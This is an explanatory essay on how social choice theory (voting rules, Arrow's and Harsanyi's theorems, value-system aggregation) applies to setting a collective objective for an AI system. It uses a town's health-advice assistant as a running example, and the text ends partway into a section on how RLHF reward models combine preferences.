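# Combining individual values into collective objectives for AI systems

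## Values, stakeholders and the objective of an AI system

An AI system needs an objective, which is whatever its designers train or instruct it to pursue, such as a reward function that scores its behaviour or a written set of principles. One system often serves many people who disagree about what it should do, so somebody has to combine their values into a single objective. This problem belongs to value alignment, the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act according to human values. It is also an old problem in economics and political philosophy, where social choice theorists study aggregation rules, the procedures that turn many people's values, rankings or scores into one collective ranking, score or choice.

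Suppose a town with one overstretched clinic adopts an AI assistant to answer residents' health questions, and the council has to decide how cautious the assistant should be. A cautious assistant would give general information and send anyone with a possibly serious symptom to the clinic. A frank one would name likely causes, explain home treatment and doses, and refer only people with recognised warning signs. Parents of small children mostly want caution. A woman who has managed her diabetes for thirty years finds caution insulting. Families on the outlying farms, an hour away by bus, want answers they can use right away. The clinic's two doctors may never use the assistant, but they want fewer needless visits and no missed heart attacks.

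Letting each resident pick a setting helps only partly. Every referral uses up an appointment that somebody else could have had, and the council still has to choose a default for the many residents who will never touch the settings. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars. Occupants who choose a fast drive save time, but the extra energy use and pollution affect everyone else, and the car needs a default for occupants who don't choose.

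### What to combine

The council might collect several different things under the name "values". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests or well-being, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. He mainly considers one person using one system, where instructions and intentions matter most within a single request. For example, a resident who asks how many tablets she can take means to ask for the safe dose, and an assistant that told her how many are in the packet would be taking her too literally. For an objective that covers the whole town, the serious candidates are preferences, interests, values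 and the moral principles that might govern all of them, and the choice among these changes the outcome.

One option is to add up residents' preferences, which the council could infer from the assistant's logs. Residents rate frank answers higher and tend to close the conversation once the assistant sends them to the clinic, so adding up these choices favours the frank setting. Gabriel gives several reasons to distrust that kind of result. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour: a resident who closes the conversation on reading "see a doctor" may be annoyed, or she may be leaving to see one. Observed choices also cover only situations people have met, so they provide the least evidence about emergencies, where a health assistant can do most harm. People choose things that hurt them, and people who have had little tend to ask for little. Asking what people would want if they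 were better informed solves some of these problems. A man who prefers not to hear about his chest pain might well want a referral if he knew the odds. But a fully informed person can still have reckless aims, and the council would be relying on its own estimate of what people would want.

If the council aims at residents' interests instead, the assistant would send the man with chest pain to the clinic whatever he prefers, and it would spare a farm family the bus trip for a cold. Gabriel finds this approach weak when residents' interests conflict, because an account of what is good for each of them does not settle who should give way. For example, a visit that reassures one resident may keep another from getting an early diagnosis.

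Values cover more than either of these. Some residents may believe that adults should be free to take their own risks. Others, including people who use the assistant every night, may believe that no machine should stand in for a doctor. If enough residents hold the second belief, the council might reject both settings and end up with an assistant that only explains what a doctor has already told the patient. Gabriel points out that in practice a system aligns with people's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs are true.

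A moral principle can rank the other candidates. One example Gabriel gives is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm somebody else. In the town, it would let the assistant answer adults frankly about their own symptoms but require more caution when a parent asks about a child. Another is to serve everyone's interests with priority for the worst-off. The council would then configure the assistant for the residents with the least access to care, which probably means frank advice with very clear warning signs. Gabriel prefers principles as the target because they can leave room for personal choice within fixed limits. He sees the task as finding principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. He does not think anyone should look for the one true moral theory and install it, since reasonable people would still reject it.

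He also cautions that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, is much closer to a moral theory that maximises a total than to one built on rights. A rule such as "never withhold emergency advice from anyone" limits how the system may maximise the total, and designers may find such limits harder to build in reliably. The method the town's supplier uses could therefore narrow the choice of objective before the council has discussed it.

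Most alignment research uses preferences as a stand-in for values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 82% took this approach, while 9% worked from principles. They also judged that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The exact figures are uncertain, though the gap between 82% and 9% is wide. Pairs of annotators agreed about three times in four on whether a paper defined value. The sample also grew out of citations to four well-known papers on training assistants from human feedback, which probably tilts it towards preference methods.

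Human raters typically compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers record these choices as preferences, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats them as judgements that an answer meets some standard, not as the wishes of the people who will use the system. A retired nurse whom the council pays to compare answers is presumably reporting what good health advice looks like, which may differ from what she would like to hear when she is ill. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and proposes aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, which all the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree. The town could then aim for something like the conduct of a good triage nurse, but it would still have to work out whose idea of a good nurse to use.

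### Four decisions before any arithmetic

Baum argues that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's views must first decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Combining them involves two decisions, one about weights and one about units, which makes four decisions in total.

The council has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, meaning anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it or are consulted. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) mentions design methods that look for indirect stakeholders as well as direct ones. Here the indirect stakeholders include the two doctors and the patient who never goes online and waits longer for an appointment. Children are harder to include because they can't vote, and Baum notes that about a quarter of living people are under fifteen. Parents can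 speak for them up to a point. Future residents have no representative unless the council appoints one. Most research doesn't address who the stakeholders are. In the sample that Smart and colleagues read, 91% of papers named no specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

The choice of what to ask people also matters, because they do not hold one consistent set of views that any sensible method would find. Baum's evidence for this comes from a review of 41 studies of discounting, which measures how much less people value a gain because it comes later. The studies found rates from minus 6% to infinity. Some of these rates imply that people value the future above the present, and others that they give it no value at all. Some of the spread comes from differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the method of measurement.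 A resident of the town may say in a survey that anyone with a lasting cough should see a doctor, and then stay at home with a cough of her own. Her answer supports the cautious setting and her behaviour the frank one, and either could be taken as her real view.

Deciding who counts does not settle how much each person counts. The obvious answer is to give each resident one vote. A system that learns from every conversation instead learns most from whoever talks to it most. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up obscenities from the Twitter users who kept feeding them to it. Under equal votes, a healthy majority with a mild opinion can outvote the few residents with diabetes, to whom the setting matters far more. Giving those residents extra weight requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another from the same choice. The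 council would have to defend that judgement to everyone whose weight went down.

Finally, the council has to decide whether to count individuals or groups. Suppose the town has three neighbourhoods of 100 residents each. In two of them, 55 people want the frank setting and 45 the cautious one; in the third, 10 want frank and 90 want cautious. Caution wins by 180 to 120 if the council counts residents, but frankness wins by two to one if it counts neighbourhoods. Baum observes that the same effect decided the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, though he also notes that grouping can protect people whom a plain majority would outvote. Gabriel raises the question on a larger scale, asking whether individuals or states should have representation in a vote on principles for AI. Researchers have no settled practice. Smart and colleagues report that most of the papers they examined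 located values in individuals and not in communities, but this is one of their less reliable findings, since the annotators' agreement on that item was barely better than chance. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles and produced a definition of value alignment that refers to conflicting demands from the values of different groups.

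Baum argues that developers cannot hand all four decisions to the AI system, because it would need a procedure for making them, and somebody has to set up that procedure with some people already included and others left out. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Developers also cannot avoid the decisions by saying nothing about them. A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of AI outputs to give each output a score, which then guides further training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when these people really disagree, fitting one reward model to all of them already aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developer sees it that way. The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) urges developers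 to decide openly which people give feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

### The capability approach

Combining interests requires an account of what makes a life go well. Gabriel points to the capability approach, from the economics of human development, within which scholars have long disputed whether groups can count as units. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the approach in lectures in 1979 and developed it through the 1980s. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it.

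The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains the two terms on which the approach rests. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in community life or being well nourished. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning they have reason to value. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, but the one fasting could eat, and Sen thinks any assessment of how they are doing should include that difference.

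Sen argues against measuring well-being by income or other resources because people differ in what they can turn resources into. For example, a bicycle gives transport to most people but not to a person without legs. This conversion depends on a person's body and surroundings, public services, local custom, and how her family shares things out. National figures show a similar gap between resources and results. In the United Nations data for 2010, South Africa had more than twice the income per head of the Philippines ($9,812 against $4,002), but its life expectancy was about 20 years shorter (52 against 72.3). In the town, every resident receives the same assistant, but a man who reads with difficulty and a woman whose husband goes through her phone get less from it than their neighbours do.

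Satisfaction fails for a different reason. People adjust their wishes to what they can expect, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Someone in poor health may sincerely report that her health is fine. Residents who have gone without a doctor for years might give superficial advice five stars, and a council that relied on these ratings would conclude that it was serving them well.

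Somebody has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that governments owe everyone a minimum level of each. She leaves the exact threshold to democratic debate but allows little trading of one capability against another. Sen declines to write a list and thinks the people concerned should choose and weigh capabilities through public reasoning and democratic procedures, though he expects them to agree only in part.

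People who weigh values differently can still agree on some rankings. In the encyclopedia's example, four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy, because each values a unit of health more than a unit of literacy. They can therefore rank these bundles without agreeing on a weight. But if the choice is between one unit of health and three of literacy, the person with a weight of a half prefers the literacy, the person with a weight of a third is indifferent, and the other two prefer the health. Public reasoning may bring their weights closer together, but if it does not, they need an aggregation rule.

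So the capability approach changes what the council would measure, but the council still has to reconcile people's differences. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not the Baum of the self-driving car work) and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation, which value alignment tends to rely on, often implicitly. Sen's proposal seems to need both, because the residents have to weigh health against literacy within a life and then deal with their differences over those weights.

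The town must still decide which rule to use to combine what its residents value, and whether a group can count as a single unit. On the first question, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets every condition that seems reasonable. To illustrate the second, suppose some of the farm families speak a minority language that the assistant handles badly, and people are slowly giving the language up. The council could record one loss to the community, or it could ask what each speaker loses and find that the grandparents lose a great deal and some of the grandchildren hardly anything. Sen's approach leans towards asking each speaker, in line with the view known as ethical individualism. Some of his critics reply that a language is not a good that can be divided among its speakers.

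## Rules for combining values and what each assumes

Suppose the council asks nine residents to rank three policies for the assistant and to score each from 0 to 10. Policy A is the frank setting. Policy B is the mixed setting based on Mill's harm principle, frank about adults' own symptoms and cautious about children's. Policy C is the cautious setting.

| Residents | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
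|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | A > B > C | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Three | C > B > A | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Two | B > C > A | 0 | 6 | 5 |

### Six rules and three winners

Plurality counts only first places. A has four, C three and B two, so A wins, although five of the nine residents rank it last.

A runoff holds a second vote between the two policies with the most first-place votes. B drops out, its two supporters move to C, and C beats A by five to four. The four residents who like A best end up with the policy they like least. If two of them had pretended that B was their favourite, B would have reached the second vote in place of A and beaten C by six to three.

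Pairwise majority compares the policies two at a time and picks the one that beats each of the others. B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, so B wins.

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives each policy points for its place in each ranking. With three policies, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. B gets 11 points and the other two get 8 each. B does well because nobody ranks it last.

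These four rules use the same nine rankings and produce three different winners. The two remaining rules use the scores. The utilitarian sum adds them, which gives A 40, B 39 and C 28, so A wins. Maximin picks the policy whose lowest individual score is highest. B's lowest score is 3, while A and C each get a zero from somebody, so B wins.

Every rule relies on an assumption that somebody could reject. Plurality treats everything below first place as irrelevant. The Borda count treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third, but the residents' scores show unequal steps. The four residents' scores drop seven points between their first and second choices and three between their second and third, while the scores of the three who favour C drop one point and then five. The sum treats a point from one resident as equal to a point from any other. Maximin ignores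 how many people hold each opinion, so B would still win if four hundred people shared the opinion of the four.

A has the highest sum because a minority feels strongly about it. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls this fanaticism, lists it among the drawbacks of adding utilities, and compares the sum with the Nash product, which multiplies people's scores. An extra point raises the product by a smaller proportion when a person's score is already high, so the product favours equality more than the sum does but less than maximin. Here the product favours B, because A and C each have a score of zero from someone, which makes their products zero.

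### Arrow's theorem

Borda and others after him studied particular rules and their faults. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains. A rule in his sense takes one ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and returns a collective ranking. He set five conditions:

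- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might hold.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one policy to another, the collective ranking puts it higher too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
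- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two policies depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people chooses among three or more alternatives. With only two alternatives, simple majority voting meets them all.

Pairwise majority fails because it can produce a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Suppose the council asks three residents. One ranks the policies A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. The third resident likes caution best, but she prefers a frank assistant to a mixed one because a mixed one might confuse people. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the council adopts, a majority prefers another.

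The nine residents avoid a cycle because their opinions fit on a line from frank to cautious, with B in the middle. Each resident likes a policy less the farther it lies from her favourite. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed that pairwise majority always gives a ranking when an odd number of voters have them. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no way of lining up the three alternatives makes all three rankings in Condorcet's cycle single-peaked. So a council that knew its residents disagreed only about caution could drop the unrestricted domain assumption and use pairwise majority without risking a cycle. The council probably doesn't know that, because some residents may care more about privacy or the cost of the service, and their rankings need not follow the same line.

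Plurality and the Borda count never produce cycles, but they fail independence, because how they rank A against C can depend on where residents place B. Suppose the two residents who rank B first move C above it. Nobody has changed their mind about A and C. Yet under plurality, A used to lead C by four to three, and now C leads A by five to four. Under the Borda count, A and C used to tie on 8 points, and now C has 10 and wins outright.

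Critics have long doubted whether that is a fault. Ian Little objected in 1952 that when people's tastes change we have a new world, and the new collective ranking need not resemble the old one. Arrow wanted a rule that people could choose before knowing anyone's preferences, so he had to consider how it would behave for all the preferences they might have. But, as Sen and others later replied to Little, a rule can cover many possible sets of preferences without any requirement linking its results across them. Independence is such a requirement, and the theorem no longer applies without it.

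Arrow's reason for considering many possible sets of preferences has practical force for developers, who choose a training method before the feedback arrives and keep using it as the population of users changes. This gives them a reason to want a rule that handles unexpected rankings, but less reason to insist on Arrow's independence condition.

Arrow described his conditions as value judgements. The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Lehtinen argues in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that the theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy if one of its conditions is normatively unacceptable. The examples so far seem to support Lehtinen's reading better, because each rule fails in a particular way and the council can ask whether that failure matters for the decision it is making.

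### What rankings leave out

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. He argued that even if people's preferences differ in strength, nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

Sen attributed much of the trouble to this restriction. In one of his examples, three people have to divide a cake, and each wants as much as possible. Under majority rule, two of them can always vote to take some from the third and share it, even if the third is the poorest. Rankings contain no information about who is poor, so no rule that uses only rankings can treat a poor person's loss differently from a rich person's.

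In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen extended Arrow's framework to let rules use scores, and examined what follows from different assumptions about comparing scores between people. Arrow's impossibility result still holds if each person's scores are on a separate scale that can't be compared with anyone else's.

The example of the nine residents shows why. Suppose we multiply every score that the four A supporters gave by 0.95. Their rankings and the relative strengths of their preferences stay the same, but A now totals 38 and B totals 38.4, so B wins the sum. If comparisons between people mean nothing, the old and new scores describe the same opinions, and the winner has changed without any change in what people think.

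The sum and maximin also need different comparisons between residents, of gains and losses for the sum and of how well off they are for maximin. Suppose the five residents who dislike A turn out to be much better off than their scores suggested, and the council adds ten points to each of their scores. The sum still picks A (by 90 to 89 and 78), because each resident's gains and losses between policies have not changed. Maximin switches from B to A, since the lowest score is now 10 under A, 3 under B and 0 under C. The council could hardly learn from a survey about the assistant's settings whether the farm families were worse off to begin with.

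Exact comparisons are often unnecessary. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can judge that the other Romans together lost more than Nero gained without knowing a precise exchange rate between his pleasure and their suffering. Suppose the council thinks it might need to scale each group's scores up or down by as much as 10%. The sum puts A and B above C under every scaling in that range, but whether A beats B depends on the scaling. The council can therefore discard C, but the sum does not settle the choice between A and B. The result is a partial ranking, like the one in the encyclopedia's example of health and literacy.

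Residents could also supply the missing information by grading each policy on a shared scale such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this also avoids Arrow's result, provided residents mean roughly the same thing by the grades. Sen also argued that comparisons can concern capabilities, such as how easily each resident can reach the clinic, rather than mental states.

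*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that economists never needed to see Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox, and that doing so led many of them to consider work on social welfare a dead end. That may be fair, but even with richer information, the council still has to defend its comparisons.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In a 1955 article, the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum without assuming one. His theorem concerns choices under risk, which fits the town's situation because nobody can know in advance which residents will fall ill. The theorem has three premises.

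The first is that each resident ranks gambles as expected-utility theory requires. This means we can assign each outcome a number, called a utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. The numbers come from her choices. For example, if she is indifferent between policy B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility for her is halfway between those of A and C.

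The second premise is that the collective also ranks gambles this way, using its own utilities. The third, a Pareto condition, is that the collective is indifferent between two gambles if every resident is, and prefers one if every resident prefers it.

From these premises it follows that the collective utility W is a weighted sum of the residents' utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + a constant

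Here u₁ is the first resident's utility and a₁ is her weight. By the Pareto condition, the collective's value for any gamble can depend only on the residents' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two policies, each resident's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for the two policies, and the collective's must be halfway between its own values for them. The formula that links the residents' utilities to the collective's value must therefore preserve halfway points, and the corresponding points for any other odds, which only a weighted sum plus a constant does.

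Maximin can conflict with the premise that the collective follows expected-utility theory. Suppose one policy gives two residents utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. Maximin values each policy at 0, so under expected-utility theory the collective should also value a coin toss between them at 0. But the toss gives each resident an expected utility of 5, so a collective that applied maximin to those expectations would value it at 5. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that preferring the toss is sensible because it gives each person a fair chance. Anyone who agrees with him should reject that premise.

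The theorem does not determine the weights. A resident's utilities have no natural unit, so doubling them all would still describe the same choices. If we treat the nine residents' scores as utilities, equal weights make A the winner, and a weight of 0.95 on each of the four makes B the winner. Both sets of weights satisfy all three premises. Choosing between them requires the interpersonal comparison that Arrow had excluded, and the theorem does not provide it.

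Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights imagines a person choosing for society with an equal chance of being any of its members. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) compares this with the later argument of the philosopher John Rawls, who also asked what rational people would accept if they did not know their place in society. Harsanyi thought they would all accept the utilitarian sum, while Rawls thought they would all accept maximin. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the nine residents could expect an average score of 4.4 from A, 4.3 from B and 3.1 from C, so Harsanyi's chooser would take A. Rawls's chooser would take B, under which nobody gets less than 3. Both men claimed unanimous consent for different rules, which suggests that the thought experiment does not settle which rule to use.

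Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark developed in 1991. The utilities in the theorem are numbers that describe how people choose among gambles, and the premises don't imply that they measure how well off people are. Suppose two residents dislike risk, so that each one's utility is the square root of her well-being. One policy leaves them with well-being of 100 and 0, and another leaves both with 36. The first has the larger total well-being (100 against 72), but the second has the larger total utility (12 against 10). A collective that added up utilities would choose the policy with less total well-being, which is not what utilitarians intended.

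Harsanyi replied that the risks a person will run to get something indicate how much it matters to her. Hilary Greaves (2017) went further in his defence, arguing that "amount of well-being" has no exact meaning against which the utilities could be judged wrong, so Harsanyi had gone as far towards utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. Her reply seems strong against the charge that the theorem measures the wrong quantity. It is less help to a council that wants to know whether a nervous resident and a reckless one have the same amount at stake, because that is a question about weights. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds, and residents may disagree about how often the assistant would miss a heart attack.

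### Fitting one value system to many people

A small group of AI researchers has tried to combine people's values directly. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) represent each person by a value system, which records how far she thinks each action promotes or demotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1. It also records how strongly she prefers each value to each of the others, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. They include the judgements about actions because people can share a value and apply it differently. At a funeral, for example, Western mourners show respect by wearing black, while many Asian mourners wear white.

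Their method, ℓp-regression, looks for the collective value system that lies closest to all the individual ones. It first combines the judgements about actions and then the preferences between values. For a single number, such as how strongly people prefer autonomy to safety, it finds the x that minimises

Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|ᵖ

where xᵢ is one person's answer, wᵢ is her weight, and p is a number from 1 upwards that the designer chooses. A larger p makes big disagreements count for more.

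Suppose seven of nine residents answer 0.2, which puts safety well ahead of autonomy, one answers 0.6 and one answers 1. With p = 1, the result is the median, 0.2, and the two dissenters have no effect. With p = 2, it is the mean, 0.33. As p goes to infinity, the method minimises the largest single disagreement, and the result is 0.6, the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers. That result puts autonomy ahead of safety, although seven of the nine residents disagree. The weights no longer matter, because only the lowest and highest answers affect the result.

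Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, and connect the egalitarian end with Rawls's concern for the worst-off. These labels are a little misleading, because the method measures how far the collective answer is from each person's opinion, not how well each person's life goes. The resident who answered 1 may be the healthiest and richest of the nine. Setting p = ∞ protects the person whose opinion is most unusual, who will often not be the person with the least well-being, as maximin applied to well-being would require.

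*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), a longer study, tested the method on a 2020 consultation about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Residents had divided 100 points among six policy options and given their reasons, and earlier researchers had used these answers to estimate how each of 795 people ranked five values. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and the protection of nature tied for first, ahead of leadership, cooperation and self-determination. With p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. With p = ∞, all five values tied, because every value had someone who ranked it first and someone else who ranked it last.

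The extremes did even worse at combining residents' views on which options each value supports. The strongest link in the data, made by about 45% of residents, was between leadership and the option in which the municipality takes charge. Since no link reached a majority, p = 1 produced a collective view in which no value supported any option. With p = ∞, every value supported every option to degree 0.5. Neither result would help a council choose between the options. The mean, at p = 2, at least preserved the percentages.

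Their other test used the European Values Study, a large survey, and assigned each of 34 countries a single preference between religiosity and permissiveness. When the researchers weighted countries by population and set p = 1, permissiveness led by 0.556 to 0.444, and the collective judgement of parenthood by same-sex couples was favourable under both values. Religiosity led at p = 3, and at p = ∞ it led by 0.58 to 0.42 and the judgement of same-sex parents had become unfavourable. Georgia, the most religious country in the data, caused much of this shift, because its preference for religiosity was 0.94 and a large p gives extreme countries more influence. With equal weights for all countries, religiosity led at every p, though only by 0.504 to 0.496 at p = 1, so which value Europe appeared to put first depended on both p and the weights.

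### Guidelines for choosing a method

Because p has such large effects, a designer needs a way to choose it. Lera-Leri and colleagues found that the same p has different effects in different datasets. In the Dutch consultation, the result was about midway between the extremes (p = 1 and p = ∞) when p was near 3, and it became practically egalitarian only above 13 for the ranking of values and above 15 for their meaning. In the European data, the midpoint fell between 2 and 3, and the results became practically egalitarian above 6 and 7, respectively. The researchers advise decision-makers to plot the result's distance from each extreme for their own data, then check how far each candidate result lies from the average person and from the most distant one. In the Dutch rankings, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a person and the collective from three places to two and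 increased the average gap by 8%. For the meaning of values, it halved the largest gap but multiplied the average gap by about seven.

That shows a council the trade-off clearly and lets it choose. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) offers more specific advice, organised around four choices.

Designers can let people interpret values for themselves or set shared definitions. Suppose two people both put security first, but one means widespread gun ownership and the other means strict gun control. A method that averages their interpretations will rank security first but define it in a way neither accepts. Abia and colleagues therefore recommend personal interpretations only where these differ slightly. Where interpretations conflict, they recommend that designers set shared definitions and, if necessary, split one value into two, such as public and private security.

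They recommend setting p at the utilitarian end for populations with fairly similar views, and at the egalitarian end where a policy matters greatly to a few people, as ramps do to people who can't use stairs. They suggest values in between to correct for uneven participation, such as when richer citizens take part more than poorer ones. This last suggestion is doubtful, because raising p gives more influence to unusual opinions. That helps poorer participants only if their opinions are unusual, and it does nothing for people who never took part. Changing the weights would address the problem more directly, at least while p is small enough for weights to matter.

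Designers also have to choose between a general method and one built for a particular decision. Abia and colleagues note that nobody has studied the formal properties of ℓp-regression in most of the settings where people might use it. They propose minimal decision divergence as an example of a purpose-built method. It selects the collective value system whose recommended actions differ least from those of the individual value systems. This makes sense for the town, where residents care much more about what the assistant tells them than about where autonomy ranks in a list of values. The method becomes harder to compute as the number of possible actions grows.

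The remaining choice is whether to calculate a result or let people deliberate towards one. Deliberation encourages voluntary compromise and can bring up arguments that surveys missed. But it is slow, its results are hard to reproduce, and groups sometimes suppress dissent or talk themselves into more extreme positions.

### Several agreements instead of one

All these methods produce a single value system for everybody, which the Dutch results suggest may represent hardly anyone. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a society by several value systems and assigns each person to one. It scores the result on how well each person's assigned value system reproduces their choices and on how much the value systems differ. Giving everyone a separate value system would do best on the first measure but would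 no longer summarise the society, and the second measure discourages near-duplicates.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm in which groups form as people compromise. Each participant has a value system and a limit on how far she will concede. The algorithm links people whose value systems are close enough. In each round, it moves each participant's value system towards those of the people linked to her and also back towards its starting point, with a stronger pull back on the values she cares about most. It cuts the link between two people when the distance between their value systems exceeds the stricter of their two limits. Each connected group eventually settles on its own shared value system. Participants exchange information only with those linked to them, so nobody needs to hold all the data.

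They ran this on the same Dutch consultation, with 876 participants. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one person. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. The researchers preferred the version with eight, in which members of a group weighted the values much more similarly. The average distance between two members' weightings was 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone belonged to one group. The groups disagreed sharply about policy. Supplying sustainable energy to the rest of the Netherlands was the best option for one group and the worst for another. In the European data, the countries split into a more religious group, mainly eastern countries together with Italy and Portugal, and a more permissive group of mainly western countries.

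Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their algorithm gave participants agreements much closer to their own value systems than ℓp-regression did. Some of that improvement is automatic, because several value systems can always fit people at least as well as one, and they measured closeness with the same formula that their algorithm maximises. They also set everyone's limits from the spread of the data rather than asking people how far they would concede. Because the test for cutting a link compares value systems that have already moved, a series of small compromises could in principle move someone farther from her starting point than her limit was meant to allow.

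Deciding what to do with several agreements is the larger difficulty. The researchers suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, which works for some decisions. The town could give each group its own setting for the assistant, but the groups would still share the clinic's appointments, so the council would have to combine their value systems to decide how many referrals each setting may generate. It would then face the same choice among aggregation rules, with groups in place of residents.

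### What impossibility results mean for AI systems

Any AI system that responds to many people's preferences can be studied as an aggregation rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes modelling deployed systems this way and testing them against the conditions that social choice theorists use. It also finds collective decisions at every stage of development, including whether to build a system, which training data to use, how to handle annotators who disagree, and what objective to set. A few people in one organisation currently make the decisions at most of these stages.

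Arrow's theorem applies to every function that turns individual rankings into a collective one, including one learned by a neural network. More data and computing power cannot produce a rule that meets all five conditions, because no such rule exists. A developer's claim that a system simply follows what people want, based on their rankings alone, is therefore incomplete, because the system must fail at least one of the conditions. The developer ought to be able to say which one.

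Arrow's theorem rules out only a combination of conditions, so it leaves open whether an AI system can serve people who disagree. A developer can have a good reason to give up one of the conditions. She might collect scores and defend the comparisons between people that scores require. She might restrict the system to questions on which people's preferences are single-peaked. Or she might accept a failure of independence, as developers often do without noticing when a reward model ranks answers much as a Borda count would. Similarly, a developer who rejects the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem has to reject one of the theorem's premises. If she accepts the sum, she still has to find the weights.

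An impossibility result guarantees only that a rule will fail for some combination of preferences, and people may not actually hold that combination. The council can check whether the choice of rule matters by running several rules on the residents' answers. If every rule picked the same policy, the choice would make no difference. The nine residents' answers lead different rules to pick different policies, but the case for some of those policies is weaker than for others. The frank setting, A, leads by one point in the sum, but that lead depends on comparing people's feelings more precisely than anybody can, so the council should not adopt A because of it.

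## How training on human feedback combines preferences

The company that supplies the town's assistant will probably show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, rather than ask residents to rank or score policies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, combines many such choices into a single objective using an aggregation rule that researchers have identified.

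### From comparisons to a reward

Training on human feedback has three steps. Annotators read a question with two possible answers and pick the better one. The developer pools all their choices and fits a reward model to them. Further training then makes the assistant give high-reward answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

For the second step, developers usually rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

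P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The developer finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so the model treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one shared opinion.

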